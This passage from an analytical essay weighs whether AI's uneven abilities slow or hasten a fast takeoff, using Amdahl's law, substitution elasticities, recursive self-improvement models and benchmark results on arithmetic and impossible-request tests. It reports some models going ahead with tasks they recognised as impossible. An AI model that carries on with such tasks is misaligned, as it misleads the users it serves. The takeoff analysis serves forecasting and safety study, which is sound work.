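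This point is strong for agents that a person directs, but it weakens if AI systems learn to choose the tasks. Lambert replies that the models will soon have the same problem, but he doesn't argue for this. He also mentions the politics of deciding which projects get computing power, which he considers a minor source of friction.

Lambert illustrates his point about parallel agents with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. Suppose a project takes one unit of time and AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster. The rest still takes 1 − *p*, and the faster part now takes *p*/*s*, so the whole project speeds up by a factor of

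speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

With *p* at 0.9, making that part ten times faster speeds up the project by a factor of 5.3. Making it 100 times faster raises the factor to 9.2. The factor cannot exceed 10, whatever the value of *s*, because the untouched tenth of the work still takes a tenth of the original time. When *s* is 100, that tenth takes up 92 per cent of the project's working hours. Engelbart's failure fits this pattern. If the chores that his tools could speed up took 30 per cent of his team's time (an invented figure), perfect tools would have made the team only 1.43 times as productive.

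The law's cap can be quite high, so it doesn't necessarily rule out a fast takeoff, though people often cite it as if it did. Suppose getting from human-level to vastly superhuman AI would take ten years of research at the ordinary pace. The table gives the shortest time AI could take to do that research.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Greatest possible speed-up | Shortest time for ten years of research |
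|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 5 years |
| 90% | 10 | 1 year |
| 95% | 20 | 6 months |
| 99% | 100 | 5 weeks |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 4 days |

If AI speeds up 90 per cent of the work, the takeoff takes at least a year, which is too long to count as fast. At 95 per cent it could take six months. A sceptic who assumes that the takeoff requires ten years of ordinary research therefore has to hold that AI will leave at least about a twentieth of the work at its old speed. A sceptic could also argue that the takeoff requires much more than ten years of research. Lambert leans this way when he cites the "complexity brake" of Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, who held that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. Allen's evidence included the number of patents per thousand people, which peaked between 1850 and 1900. Patents are a crude measure of creativity, and a falling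 rate per person is weak evidence about AI researchers, whose numbers can grow as fast as companies can buy chips.

A weak ability is a bottleneck only if the work needs it and nothing else can supply it. Counting letters is not a bottleneck, because AI research seldom calls for it and a line of code does it perfectly. Failures like the one on the car-wash question are more plausible bottlenecks. If a system sometimes misses an unstated condition, and only a person can tell when it has, then a person has to read everything that matters. By Amdahl's law, if a check that only a person can do used to take 1 per cent of a project's time, the project can speed up by a factor of at most 100, however fast the rest becomes.

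### Whether strengths can make up for weaknesses

Amdahl's law assumes that a project needs a fixed amount of every task. Real work is often more flexible. A laboratory with plenty of programmers and few chips can have the programmers write code that uses the chips better. Economists describe this flexibility with a constant-elasticity function. For two equally weighted tasks, with *x₁* and *x₂* as the amounts done of each, output is

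Y = (½·x₁^ρ + ½·x₂^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The number σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of the other. Start with both amounts at 1, so that output is also 1, then improve the first task 100-fold and leave the second alone. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the new output is

Y = 1 / (½ × 1/100 + ½ × 1) ≈ 1.98

If σ is 2, ρ is ½ and

Y = (½ × 10 + ½ × 1)² = 5.5² = 30.25

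The same improvement doubles output in one case and multiplies it by 30 in the other. The next table adds two more values and shows the ceiling on output if the first task improves without limit.

| Elasticity σ | Output after a 100-fold improvement in one task | Ceiling on output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | none |
| 2 | 30.25 | none |

Whether σ is below or above 1 therefore settles whether a bottleneck exists at all. Take the two tasks to be designing experiments and running them. If every good design still needs a full run before anyone learns from it, 100 times as many designs mostly wait in a queue. If a sufficiently clever design can predict the result, or get it from a much smaller run, then design takes over part of the job of running, and the improvement keeps paying. (At an elasticity of 0.5 the function gives the same answer as Amdahl's law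 with *p* at one-half and *s* at 100.)

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, calls necessary tasks of this kind weak links. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), he points out that our desktop computers have 100 million times as many transistors as those of the 1970s, but we are not 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert.

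With a colleague he has tried to measure how much such links matter. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, set σ at 0.3 for the whole American economy. They base this on studies of how easily firms replace workers with machines, which mostly find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7, and they argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower still. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *c* of costs, and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

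(1 / (1 − c))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software makes up about 2 per cent of the economy. If it became infinitely productive, output would rise by less than 1 per cent with σ at 0.3 and by 2 per cent with σ at 0.5. Mental work that someone could do remotely on a computer makes up perhaps a third of the economy. If all of that work became infinitely productive, output would rise by less than 20 per cent with σ at 0.3 and by 50 per cent with σ at 0.5. With σ at 0.75 it would more than triple, so the conclusion is very sensitive to the value of σ, which nobody knows precisely.

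Jones and Tonetti's most interesting evidence is the share of national income that goes to owners of computers. If σ were above 1, a vast increase in computing power should have raised that share. It rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent during the boom of the late 1990s but has since dropped to 3.0 per cent, because computing became so cheap as it became abundant. According to The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson found broader evidence in US data that uneven innovation across industries had slowed overall productivity growth.

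All of these figures describe whole economies, which include work such as childcare that no amount of software can do. AI research is much narrower, and its elasticity could be higher. It could also be lower, if the essential inputs are ideas and chips and neither can replace the other. Firms also find substitutes more easily over ten years than over ten weeks, because they have to redesign the work, retrain people and build new equipment. A fast takeoff lasts for months at most, so the short-run elasticity is the relevant one, and this favours the sceptic. A believer can answer that AI systems would do much of the redesigning themselves, and faster than people would.

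### When the weak links give way

The calculations so far hold *p* fixed, but better AI should raise it. Historical evidence suggests that most productivity growth came from machines taking over new tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that American private business would have lost 87 per cent of its productivity growth from 1950 to 2023 if machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did but had taken over no new ones. This estimate is preliminary and relies on ChatGPT's answers about which tasks firms had automated and when. It falls to 57 per cent if σ is 0.1 rather than 0.3.

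As *p* rises, most of the speedup comes at the end. If a project consists of ten equal tasks and AI makes them 1,000 times faster, one after another, the project runs twice as fast after five tasks, about ten times as fast after nine, and 1,000 times as fast after the tenth. An observer would see modest, steady progress over the first nine tasks and then a hundredfold jump.

The argument from timing is hard to combine with the argument from bottlenecks. Early abilities spread out the change only if they help a good deal on their own, which requires that tasks can substitute for one another. Without such substitution, early abilities help little and the gains bunch up at the end, so strong bottlenecks delay a takeoff but also make it more abrupt.

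A critic can reply that the last task won't suddenly become 1,000 times faster. The last tasks are presumably last because they are the hardest to automate, and they may improve slowly. In the example, if the tenth task becomes only ten times faster, the project's speed rises from about 10 to about 92, and each further gain depends almost entirely on that task. The slowest necessary task does limit the project's speed, but the argument includes no reason to think that this task will improve slowly once AI systems start on it. Such a reason has to come from the task itself. For example, a training run might take three months because chips are scarce, while an approval might take three months because a committee meets quarterly, though it could meet more often.

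Machines may never do some tasks. Jones and Tonetti consider an economy in which people always do 5 per cent of the tasks, such as running a kindergarten class or calming a patient with dementia. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.3, infinite productivity at the other 95 per cent multiplies output by only about 3.6, and growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes, because automation produces new ideas and those ideas lead to more automation, a loop that they call a flywheel. Even then the explosion is slow, with incomes becoming infinite around 2060 when they assume that the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has.

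Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement between the two groups to weak links. Results within the model, however, depend a good deal on when automation happens. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of Jones's case but forecasts growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, against 13 per cent in Jones's fastest scenario, because it assumes earlier automation. An economy doubles in a little under six years at 13 per cent and in about two years and eight months at 30 per cent. Both are slower than a takeoff in days or months, but they measure economic growth, whereas takeoff speed concerns the abilities of AI systems. Those abilities could in principle soar while most people's work carried on much as before, provided that AI research alone is enough to drive the process.

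People can also reorganise the work around a weak point. Jones and Tonetti's equations allow for some of this. They note that machines substitute for labour more easily once firms can change which tasks they automate, so the effective elasticity is higher than σ. Toner expects organisations that redesign their work around AI's uneven strengths to gain a large advantage over those that wait for a machine that can fill an existing job. In AI research this might mean replacing one huge experiment with many small ones, or writing code in a form that a program can check, so that nobody has to read it. Smaller experiments help only if they predict the result of the large one. If they don't, the laboratory will face the bottleneck when it trains the large model.

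Lambert doubts that any reorganisation within present methods will be enough. He thinks AI will make the field extremely good at improving its current approach, but that new categories of AI may need a different approach that present systems don't supply. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* considers whether self-improving systems might find the new approach themselves and so escape diminishing returns. It expects a version of this within the coming decade, at first through researchers and AI agents working together on problems that neither could solve alone. If so, people will remain necessary to the work for some time, and Amdahl's law matters most in that situation.

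None of the three arguments gives much reason to expect safety in the meantime. Production depends on many tasks, and disrupting just one can be enough to halt it. Jones points out that a system with superhuman skill at software and no other remarkable ability could help someone attack the financial system, long before AI has improved enough tasks to make anyone much richer.

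## The case that a lopsided system is enough

Some people who accept that AI abilities are uneven still expect a fast takeoff, because they think only the abilities needed for AI research matter. AI research can go no faster than its slowest necessary task, but most of what people can do isn't necessary for it. A system could be bad at driving, poetry and children's riddles without delaying the development of its successor.

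Good's original argument supports the view that a lopsided system is enough. His definition of an ultraintelligent machine covers all intellectual activities, but he infers an intelligence explosion from only one of them, the design of machines. Removing the others from the definition would not weaken the inference. Step 1 of the simple-task argument still holds, since the system must match the best AI researchers, but Step 2 matters only where research includes elementary tasks.

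Later writers have mostly required only that the system be good at AI research. The economist Tom Cunningham collected their definitions in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). One, from Eth and Davidson in 2025, requires a system that could replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company. The scenario *AI 2027* distinguishes a "superhuman AI researcher", which does the best human researcher's job faster and cheaply, from a superintelligence, which is much better than people at every cognitive task. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also starts from expert-level ability at AI research.

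The simplest way to make the restriction explicit is to define intelligence here as the ability to do AI research. Miscounting the r's in "barrier" is then no evidence against a system's intelligence unless AI research requires counting letters. But this definition doesn't support conclusions about other abilities. A machine whose intelligence explodes in this sense has become extremely good at building AI, and we would need a further argument to conclude that the AI it builds will be good at medicine or military strategy.

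Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, express the same idea in equations. They separate a narrow capability *C₁*, which helps to improve algorithms, from a broad capability *C₂*, which affects the rest of the economy. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI algorithms and *Ȧ* the rate at which it rises. An elasticity ε(Y, X) is the percentage change in Y that a 1 per cent rise in X causes. Progress in algorithms then speeds up without extra people or chips if

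ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C₁) × ε(C₁, A) > 1

The first term describes how past discoveries affect the rate of new ones. In most industries it is well below one, because good ideas get harder to find. The second term describes the loop in which better algorithms raise the narrow capability, which in turn produces better algorithms. If the first term were 0.4 and the two elasticities in the loop were 0.5 and 1.5, the total would be 0.4 + (0.5 × 1.5) = 1.15, and progress would accelerate.

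The loop doesn't depend on the broad capability *C₂*, so a system can drive it while remaining poor at most other things. Faster progress in algorithms also need not speed up progress in *C₂*, which might stall for lack of data about other kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues call their clean division of capabilities a strong simplification. They think a narrow acceleration would plausibly extend to much of coding and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

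But AI research is itself a broad job. A system that only does research doesn't need to write poetry or fix plumbing, but it does need to notice unstated conditions, as researchers do every day. Even within research, AI may speed up only some of the work. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce "growth spurts", which end when the part that AI doesn't improve limits progress, or when the improved part approaches a ceiling. For example, if the code that runs on a chip already uses half of the chip's capacity, better programming can at most double its speed. METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, lists abilities specific to research among the reasons that an acceleration might fizzle out, but considers none of the evidence for such limits overwhelming.

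### Repairing its own gaps

According to Toner, the usual reply to any list of AI's weaknesses is that they will last only until AI can do AI research. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) quotes a fuller version. In that version, robotics might take longer and regulation might slow the use of AI in medicine or law, but once models can automate AI research, there could be millions of automated researchers, with "the automated AI engineers themselves solving all the remaining bottlenecks".

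Repairing Bhatia's puzzle-solver involves noticing its failures on easy boards, tracing them to the training data, adding the missing boards, retraining the model and checking that it can still solve the hard ones. A competent AI researcher could do this in an afternoon, and an AI system could presumably fix thousands of such gaps at once.

Noticing the failure is the hardest step to automate. A system that misses an unstated condition when answering a question may well miss it again when marking the answer. Suppose a system has 100 weaknesses, and it detects and repairs 80 of them. If each repaired version can detect and repair half of the weaknesses that remain, fewer than one will be left after five more rounds. But if the remaining 20 share a cause that also hides them from the system, they will still be there after any number of rounds.

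Outside evidence, such as a failed experiment, a user's complaint, or a different answer from another model, can break the deadlock, as it does in Hall's scientific community. AI research has an advantage here because many of its experiments give a clear result within hours, but this helps less with faults that show up only in how useful a model is to people outside the laboratory.

The repair argument also assumes part of what critics dispute. It starts with models that can already automate AI research and explains how weaknesses in robotics or law would then disappear. That is a good reply to anyone who expects AI's unevenness across the economy to last indefinitely, but it doesn't answer Lambert, who points to weaknesses in AI research itself. A system needs those research abilities before it can take over the repairs. A partly competent system could fix some of its own research faults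 while people fixed the others, but the speed of part of the work would then still depend on people.

### When the last skill arrives

Unevenness could also be a reason to expect a sudden change. If a job requires a minimum level in each of many skills, a system can't do the job until its weakest skill reaches the minimum. By then its other skills may be far above the human level. Moravec's paradox suggests that by the time a machine matched people at skills evolution has refined, such as seeing and everyday common sense, it might already be vastly better than us at mathematics and engineering.

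AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a 2018 review of such arguments, calls this one "uneven skills". Its example is self-driving cars. By the time they are safe enough to drive in all circumstances, they might be much better than people at noticing bicycles, so cyclists' safety could jump when the cars become common.

AI Impacts concluded that the argument fails as it stands, for two reasons. First, it implies that a large jump should happen whenever one kind of process replaces another. Such replacements are common, but large jumps in technology are rare. AI Impacts had verified only about five that equalled more than ten years of earlier progress. Second, people seldom have to replace a worker all at once. Drivers already use computers to navigate, so self-driving cars won't cause a jump in navigation. AI Impacts acknowledges that some of a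 machine's strengths can't be used until it takes over the whole job, since a car's fast reactions don't help a person who is still steering.

A worked example shows how much the second objection matters. Suppose a research job has ten equal parts, each requiring a different skill, and a system's speed at every skill grows by 50 per cent a year. The first skill reaches the speed of a human expert this year, and one more does so each year after that. When the tenth arrives, nine years from now, the system does the first part 38 times as fast as a person. As a fraction of the time a person needs, the whole job takes

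(1 + 2/3 + (2/3)² + … + (2/3)⁹) / 10 ≈ 0.295

The system is therefore about 3.4 times as fast as a person on the first day it can do the job alone. A year earlier, a person could have done the tenth part and left the other nine to the system, finishing in 0.392 of the usual time, or about 2.6 times as fast. Gaining the last skill then makes each project only a third faster, whereas the change would be abrupt if nobody could use the system until it had that skill.

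A better version of the argument concerns the number of projects completed. Suppose the laboratory has 100 researchers and enough chips to run 10,000 copies of the system. As long as a person must do a tenth of every project, 100 people can complete at most 1,000 projects in the time one person would take to complete one alone. Once the copies can do everything, they can complete about 34,000 in the same time. The jump comes from no longer needing people, and better teamwork beforehand would not remove it.

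This calculation makes the argument look somewhat stronger than it is. Many of the 34,000 projects would duplicate one another, and the chips would also have to run the experiments. A laboratory with only 100 researchers would have had little reason to buy so many chips in advance for research alone, but AI companies have other uses for them, such as serving customers, and could switch them to research when the system acquired the last skill.

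### Whether evolution is a precedent

Human evolution looks like an example of sudden completion. Chimpanzees see, climb and manage their social lives very well, but they can't follow a complicated sentence. Over several million years our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size, a small increase by the standards of computing, and the result was a species that does science. Lopsidedness would explain this, because if apes lacked little besides symbolic thought, adding it would have completed a set of abilities that had taken hundreds of millions of years to evolve.

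Someone can accept this explanation and still doubt that AI will develop the same way. Evolution left symbolic thought undeveloped while it refined other abilities, but AI researchers have worked on symbols from the beginning, along with vision, language and planning. On this view, a similar jump would require the whole field to neglect some crucial ability for decades while the others advanced. Even a jump might not leave one project far ahead, because a company can copy a competitor's new ability, whereas dolphins couldn't copy the apes'.

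This reply is weak because a field can lack an ability despite trying to develop it. Researchers worked on computer vision for decades before deep learning suddenly improved it. Developers may be trying hard to teach models good research judgement and failing because nobody can grade it automatically. If someone then finds a method that works, models will add good research judgement to abilities that are already highly developed.

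AI Impacts doubts the precedent for a different reason. Evolution wasn't aiming at science or technology, so how quickly people acquired them may be a poor guide to progress towards goals that engineers pursue deliberately. Our success might also owe more to language and shared knowledge than to better individual brains. AI Impacts was equally unconvinced by the argument that a feedback loop would produce an intelligence explosion, because such loops are common in the world and seldom come to dominate it. Its review said that quantitative models pointing to very fast growth would strengthen the case, and economists have since built some.

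### How much of the research AI must do

Most of these models assume that chips and human researchers stay fixed, so that only software improves. Let *A* be the level of the software, measured by how much useful work it gets from a given stock of chips, and let *R* be the total research input. The growth rate of *A* is

g = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

δ is a constant. The exponent λ, which is at most one, allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. The exponent β, which is above zero, allows for ideas getting harder to find. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, doubling the research input raises the growth rate by 52 per cent, while doubling the level of the software cuts it by 29 per cent.

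Better software also supplies more AI labour, because the same chips can do more work. If AI does a share α of the research, and tasks can substitute for one another moderately well (an elasticity of 1), then *R* is proportional to *A^α*. Putting this into the first equation gives

g ∝ A^(αλ − β)

Growth speeds up only if α is greater than β/λ. With the figures above, λ/β is 1.2, so AI has to do more than 83 per cent of the research. At that threshold the software grows at a steady exponential rate, and below it growth slows. On this account, a lopsided system is enough if its gaps cover less than a sixth of the work.

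Clearing the threshold doesn't guarantee a fast takeoff. With the same λ and β and full automation, each doubling of *A* raises the growth rate by only 7 per cent. If the first doubling takes a month, a thousandfold improvement takes seven and a half months, compared with ten months at a constant rate. Most of the speed in this example comes from how quickly the first doubling happens, which the threshold doesn't determine.

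The ratio λ/β is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* collects several groups' estimates of it, based on the history of particular fields. These include estimates by Davidson and Houlden, Erdil and colleagues, and Ho and Whitfill, along with a new one by the paper's author, Karthik Tadepalli. The last two columns of the table below convert each estimate into the share of research that AI would have to do.

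| Estimate | λ/β | Range | Share needed | Share needed across the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | impossible | impossible to 89% |
| Tadepalli, mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 93% | impossible to 40% |
| Davidson and Houlden, computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 83% | impossible to 28% |
| Ho and Whitfill, computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 79% | impossible to 48% |
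| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 53% | 93% to 31% |

"Impossible" means that λ/β is below one, so even full automation would not accelerate growth with a fixed number of chips. Four of the five ranges include that possibility. Eth and Davidson give only a range, from 1 to 4. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the chance that the software loop alone could sustain an acceleration at about 50 per cent, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation. The 83 per cent figure is therefore a convenient illustration, and one could defend almost any threshold by picking a different row.

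### When tasks substitute poorly

The 83 per cent threshold also assumes an elasticity of 1. If tasks substitute less well than that, the part that only people can do becomes more important as AI labour grows. Suppose the elasticity is 0.5, and measure AI labour *X* in multiples of the human research staff. The model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* then gives

R = 1 / (α²/X + (1 − α)²)

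With α at 0.9 and AI labour at nine times the human staff, every task gets the same amount of labour and *R* is 10. A 1 per cent rise in AI labour raises *R* by 0.9 per cent, above the 0.83 required. But when AI labour reaches 81 times the human staff, *R* is 50 and the same 1 per cent rise adds only 0.5 per cent. *R* can never exceed 100, however much AI labour there is. The next table shows how long the acceleration lasts if the automated share stays fixed and λ/β is still 1.2.

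| Share AI can do | AI labour at the start | AI labour when growth stops speeding up | Increase before that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 16 | 1.8-fold |
| 99% | 99 | 1,960 | 20-fold |
| 99.9% | 999 | 199,600 | 200-fold |

No fixed share of the work below 100 per cent can sustain the acceleration, so the threshold is 100 per cent. This is the most exact form of the uneven-capability objection. But the table also gives some support to the other side. A system that can do 99 per cent of the work fails the test only after its labour has grown 20-fold, and a great deal may have happened by then.

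The automated share need not stay fixed either. At an elasticity of 0.5, each halving of the work that only people can do makes the ceiling on *R* four times as high. Tadepalli therefore replaces the single threshold with two conditions. Let η be the percentage by which AI labour per chip rises when *A* rises by 1 per cent, μ the percentage by which the human-only share shrinks, and σ the elasticity of substitution. A self-sustaining acceleration requires both

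λη > β and λμ > (1 − σ)β

The first condition ensures enough AI labour, and the second ensures that people's remaining tasks shrink fast enough to make use of it. If both hold, AI never has to do every task. Tadepalli has another reason for counting tasks as well as labour. If research input were a single quantity, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and the same doubt applies to a million copies of a mediocre AI researcher.

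Each condition can be written as a return that has to exceed one. Tadepalli estimates 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52, and 3.45 for the shrinking human share, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. In 200,000 random draws from plausible values, both conditions held 49 per cent of the time. He warns that this 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of draws, which suggests that too little AI labour is a more likely obstacle than tasks AI can't do.

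That last result should not reassure anyone who worries about uneven ability. To estimate how fast the human-only share is shrinking, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. He assumes that a model can do every research task shorter than some threshold and none that is longer, so each doubling of the threshold automates about 60 per cent of the remaining work. His assumption is step 2 of the simple-task argument, with length in place of difficulty. If models keep failing at some short tasks while they master long ones, some work will still need humans however long the time horizon gets. If that is 1 per cent of the work, the middle row of the last table applies.

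### From the threshold to the speed of takeoff

Cunningham and colleagues estimate a threshold differently, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research input both triple every year. By their figures, tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index. To keep the loop going without more people or chips, those seven points would have to roughly triple research productivity, an increase of about 15 per cent per point. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9 per cent per point, which would make research a little less than twice as productive over seven points. They conclude that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger.

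The threshold is lower if the output from AI also pays for more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy in which higher output finances further research. In the simulation, fully automating software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors produces a mathematical singularity within six years, and bottlenecks don't prevent it if automation advances fast enough. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* reports a calculation in which automating only 13 per cent of tasks is enough, if every sector automates equally. Neither figure can replace the 83 per cent, which assumes a constant stock of chips. Because chip factories take years to build, these results are better evidence for an eventual explosion than for a fast takeoff.

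Even the software loop has a delay. Forethought estimates that training a leading new model takes about three months, though later adjustments to a trained model take much less time. At that rate, a nine-month takeoff would have room for only three new models. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, calls this delay the generation time. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, he proves that growth can't approach infinity at a finite date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. Growth can still be faster than exponential with a fixed delay, so a fast takeoff isn't ruled out, but each generation would have to be a very large improvement on the last.

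Ord also points out that a model in which *A* stands for efficiency describes an explosion of labour, not of intelligence. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could work on becoming more intelligent as well as more efficient. For a lopsided system, this bound may be too high, because extra copies have the same gaps as the original.

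## Measurements of how reliably strong systems do simple tasks

If machines found the same tasks easy and hard as people do, a system's errors on easy tasks would disappear first as it became more capable in general. Researchers have been able to test this since language models became good enough to attempt both easy and hard tasks.

OpenAI's GPT-3 seemed to fit the prediction. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) reported that the largest version, given some worked examples, got practically every two-digit addition right, but only about 80 per cent of three-digit additions, 25 per cent of four-digit ones and 9 per cent of five-digit ones. People also find longer additions harder, but their accuracy doesn't fall so steeply, because a child who can reliably add three-digit numbers has a method that also works for five digits.

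Zhou and colleagues tested the prediction more broadly in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024). They gave successive models from three families addition problems, anagrams, questions about places, science questions and tasks that involved rearranging information. They ranked the items by how hard people should find them, using measures such as the number of carries in a sum or letters in an anagram. Items that were harder for people were generally harder for the models too, which supports step 2 of the simple-task argument as a tendency. But even the largest models were not reliably correct at any level of difficulty, and they failed some very easy items while solving much harder ones.

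Developers had not yet trained any of these models to reason at length before answering. Such training has since greatly changed the results for arithmetic.

### Sums

Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, asked models to add two numbers of equal length and write just the answer. They tested 100 pairs of numbers at each length from 1 to 100 digits. The accuracy of Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three other models fell well below 100 per cent as the numbers grew, and most made some errors at 20 digits. GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, probably because its tokenizer groups digits in threes, so an extra digit could make a sum easier.

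When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code, it usually wrote a short program and its accuracy stayed high. It still made errors when it did not use the tool or miscopied the tool's answer. Hofstadter had expected something similar of a thinking machine with a pocket calculator.

The best models of late 2026 do far better, apparently without tools. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) gave ten language models 220 problems on 31 October 2026 and let them reason before answering. The table shows how many problems six of the models got exactly right.

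| Model | Sums of 10 and 30 digits (of 40) | Sums of 100 digits (of 20) | Sums of 300 digits (of 20) | Sums of 1,000 digits (of 20) | Products of 2 to 10 digits (of 80) | Products of 15 and 20 digits (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40 | 20 | 18 | 19 | 80 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40 | 20 | 19 | 17 | 80 | 40 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 40 | 20 | 18 | 9 | 80 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 40 | 19 | 18 | 2 | 80 | 40 |
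| GLM-5.3 | 39 | 11 | 4 | 0 | 80 | 18 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 30 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 69 | 13 |

The leading three models each got 100 out of 100 problems right when the arithmetic resembled schoolwork, with sums of up to 30 digits or products of up to six-digit numbers. A perfect score on 100 problems makes an error rate above 3 per cent unlikely, but can't exclude a rate of 1 per cent. If errors in the 1,000-digit sums were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 made fewer than two per 10,000 columns, a rate few people could match on paper.

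Models still do worse on some tasks that people would find easier. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers by the school method takes 400 single-digit multiplications and then a long addition, while adding two 300-digit numbers takes 300 easy column additions. The leading three models got all 60 products right but only 55 of the 60 sums. Five errors are too few to establish much, but the pattern is stronger in GLM-5.3, which got every ten-digit product right and only 11 of 20 hundred-digit sums. Most of its failures came from reaching its token limit, so they may have more to do with how concisely it writes out a long sum than with whether it can add.

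The remaining errors are hard to spot. When GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 got a sum wrong, they gave the answer in the same form as their correct ones, with between one and 637 wrong digits. They had finished well within their allowance, so they had room to check the sum again. This kind of lapse in self-monitoring would matter in research, although the sums were enormous and nobody had told the models that mistakes would have serious consequences.

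Most of models' skill at multiplication depends on writing out the steps. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most models can solve over 90 per cent of three-digit multiplications without written reasoning, but even frontier models cannot do five-digit multiplication without it.

A larger model is also not always more reliable. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five small models 16,991 multiplications to answer immediately. Qwen3.5-0.8B, with 0.8 billion parameters, got 60.8 per cent right, while the two-billion-parameter model from the same family got 56.4 per cent. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained specially for mathematics got 50.4 per cent. The two-billion-parameter model's wrong answers were off by only 1.1 per cent on average, so checking them against a rough estimate would often miss the errors.

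Mohsenvand's main experiment separates arithmetic from general ability. On its own, Qwen3.5-0.8B solved at most 23 of his 220 problems. He then trained a small add-on for the model and had it work on a sheet of digits, where it saw only three cells at a time, such as two digits and a carry. The model wrote the result of each step, and an ordinary program moved it to the next. Only 2,446 views can occur, and nothing else affects a step, so if the model is right on every view and the program sequences the steps correctly, the model must be right on sums of any length. It passed all 2,446 and then solved all 220 problems, three more than GPT-6.1 Sol.

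Reliable arithmetic therefore doesn't require much general ability, at least when a conventional program supplies the method. Training a model to do it may even weaken other abilities. A version that Mohsenvand trained to hold a conversation and decide for itself when to use the sheet did 5.8 percentage points worse than the original model on new grade-school word problems.

### Trick questions

Success on the car-wash question depends heavily on the surrounding text. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6, given only instructions to reason in a structured way, correctly recommended driving in all 100 trials. When the same instructions were inside the longer prompts of a working product, the model recommended driving in none of 20 trials with one prompt and six of 20 with another. Only two of those six answers mentioned that the car had to be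 at the car wash.

The same model can do perfectly or very badly on the same question depending on its instructions, so a perfect score under ideal instructions is weak evidence that it will do as well in practical use, where prompts are long.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* extends the question into a benchmark called SaliTrap, with 1,145 requests that can't be carried out as stated. For example, a person might want to carry water in a slotted spoon, fuel a battery-electric car at a petrol station, or pay with a photograph of banknotes. Each request includes figures that could prompt a model to calculate. A model passes if it says the request is impossible and doesn't go ahead anyway.

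Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest pass rate of the 12 models, at 54.8 per cent. GPT-5.5 passed 45.5 per cent of the time, and eight of the models passed less than 30 per cent. The researchers generated many candidate requests, tried them on a strong model, and selected or rewrote them to cause failures. The results therefore show that such failures are easy to find, but they don't measure how often ordinary users encounter them.

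Opus 4.7 did better than Opus 4.6, and GPT-5.5 better than GPT-5.4, as one would expect if common sense improved with general ability. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed only 14.4 per cent of the time, less than the older DeepSeek-R1 at 23.8 per cent. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the best open model in Mohsenvand's arithmetic test, so being good at long sums evidently didn't make it good at noticing that a task is impossible.

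Models sometimes comply even when they recognise that a task is impossible, as GLM-5.1 did in 44 per cent of all its answers. When the researchers asked about the underlying facts without the misleading task, the models could often supply the knowledge they had failed to use, and simple changes to the instructions removed much of the problem. In the terms Grzankowski and colleagues apply to language models, these are largely failures of performance rather than competence.

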